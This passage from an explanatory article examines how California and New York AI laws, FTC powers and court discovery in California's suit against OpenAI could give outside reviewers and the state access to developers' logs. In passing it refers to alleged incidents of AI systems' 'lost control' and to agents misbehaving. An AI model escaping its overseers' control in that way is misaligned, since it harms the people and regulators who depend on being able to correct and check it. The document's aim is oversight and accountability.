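California's SB 53 could make some promises about outside reviewers enforceable. It requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to comply with that framework. OpenAI's framework under the law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If OpenAI promised reviewers employee-like access in that document and broke the promise, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The duty to comply with the framework doesn't cover a promise that Sam Altman makes only in a post on X.

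The law protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with suitable authority inside the company. It does not list embedded evaluators among these recipients, so an engineer who reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general has clearer protection than one who reports it to an embedded evaluator such as Apollo.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of asking for logs before the company overwrites them, but the report is still the developer's own account of the incident.

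Two California bills from 2025 concern outside reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, so a certifier could require logs as a condition of the certificate but couldn't force a developer that didn't want one to hand them over. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditor misconduct. That might deter the conflicts of interest that evaluators worry about, but it wouldn't entitle auditors to records. Goyal, Cen and Ho note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. Such a requirement would give auditors access to logs only if the law explicitly granted it.

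### Investigations and California's suit against OpenAI

General legal powers currently give investigators access to more company records than the AI laws of either state do. Tom's Guide reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. The agency can demand documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court. The material normally stays confidential, so the public may learn little of what an investigation finds.

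In California's November suit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges the 80 incidents of lost control and an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" and rapid development over safety, according to ITPro. The complaint doesn't give the state OpenAI's logs. If the case goes ahead, the state could obtain them through discovery, when each side demands evidence from the other.

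In a California state court, a party can demand to inspect, copy, test or sample relevant electronic records that the other side holds, and federal courts have similar rules. The state could ask for transcripts from all 80 incidents, the training records that Wijk and colleagues could not examine, and the June alert with the messages that followed it. Because Bonta's allegations concern the company's culture, he could also seek internal chats, emails and board papers, and question employees under oath. The right to test electronic records might support a request to run HPIM again. OpenAI would have a serious security objection, which a judge would have to weigh.

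Raw logs may be easier to obtain in a lawsuit than the developer's analysis of them. Communications with lawyers, and some work that lawyers commission for a case, are privileged, so the other side usually can't demand them. A log that already existed does not become privileged because a lawyer later collected it. In a voluntary review, however, the developer would usually rather hand over its own summary than the log.

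OpenAI can object that a demand is irrelevant or too burdensome, and it can ask for a protective order that limits who sees trade secrets. The state's lawyers and experts might then read complete transcripts that they are not allowed to discuss in public. Records used at trial are usually public unless a judge finds a strong enough reason to seal them. If the two sides settle before trial, discovery ends and most of what the state received may never become public.

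A lawsuit is slow, and the state will look for evidence that supports its claims rather than a balanced account of how often agents misbehave. But a company facing a suit must immediately preserve relevant evidence. If OpenAI deliberately destroyed transcripts now, a court could fine it, tell the jury to assume that the missing records were unfavourable, or in an extreme case decide the suit against it.
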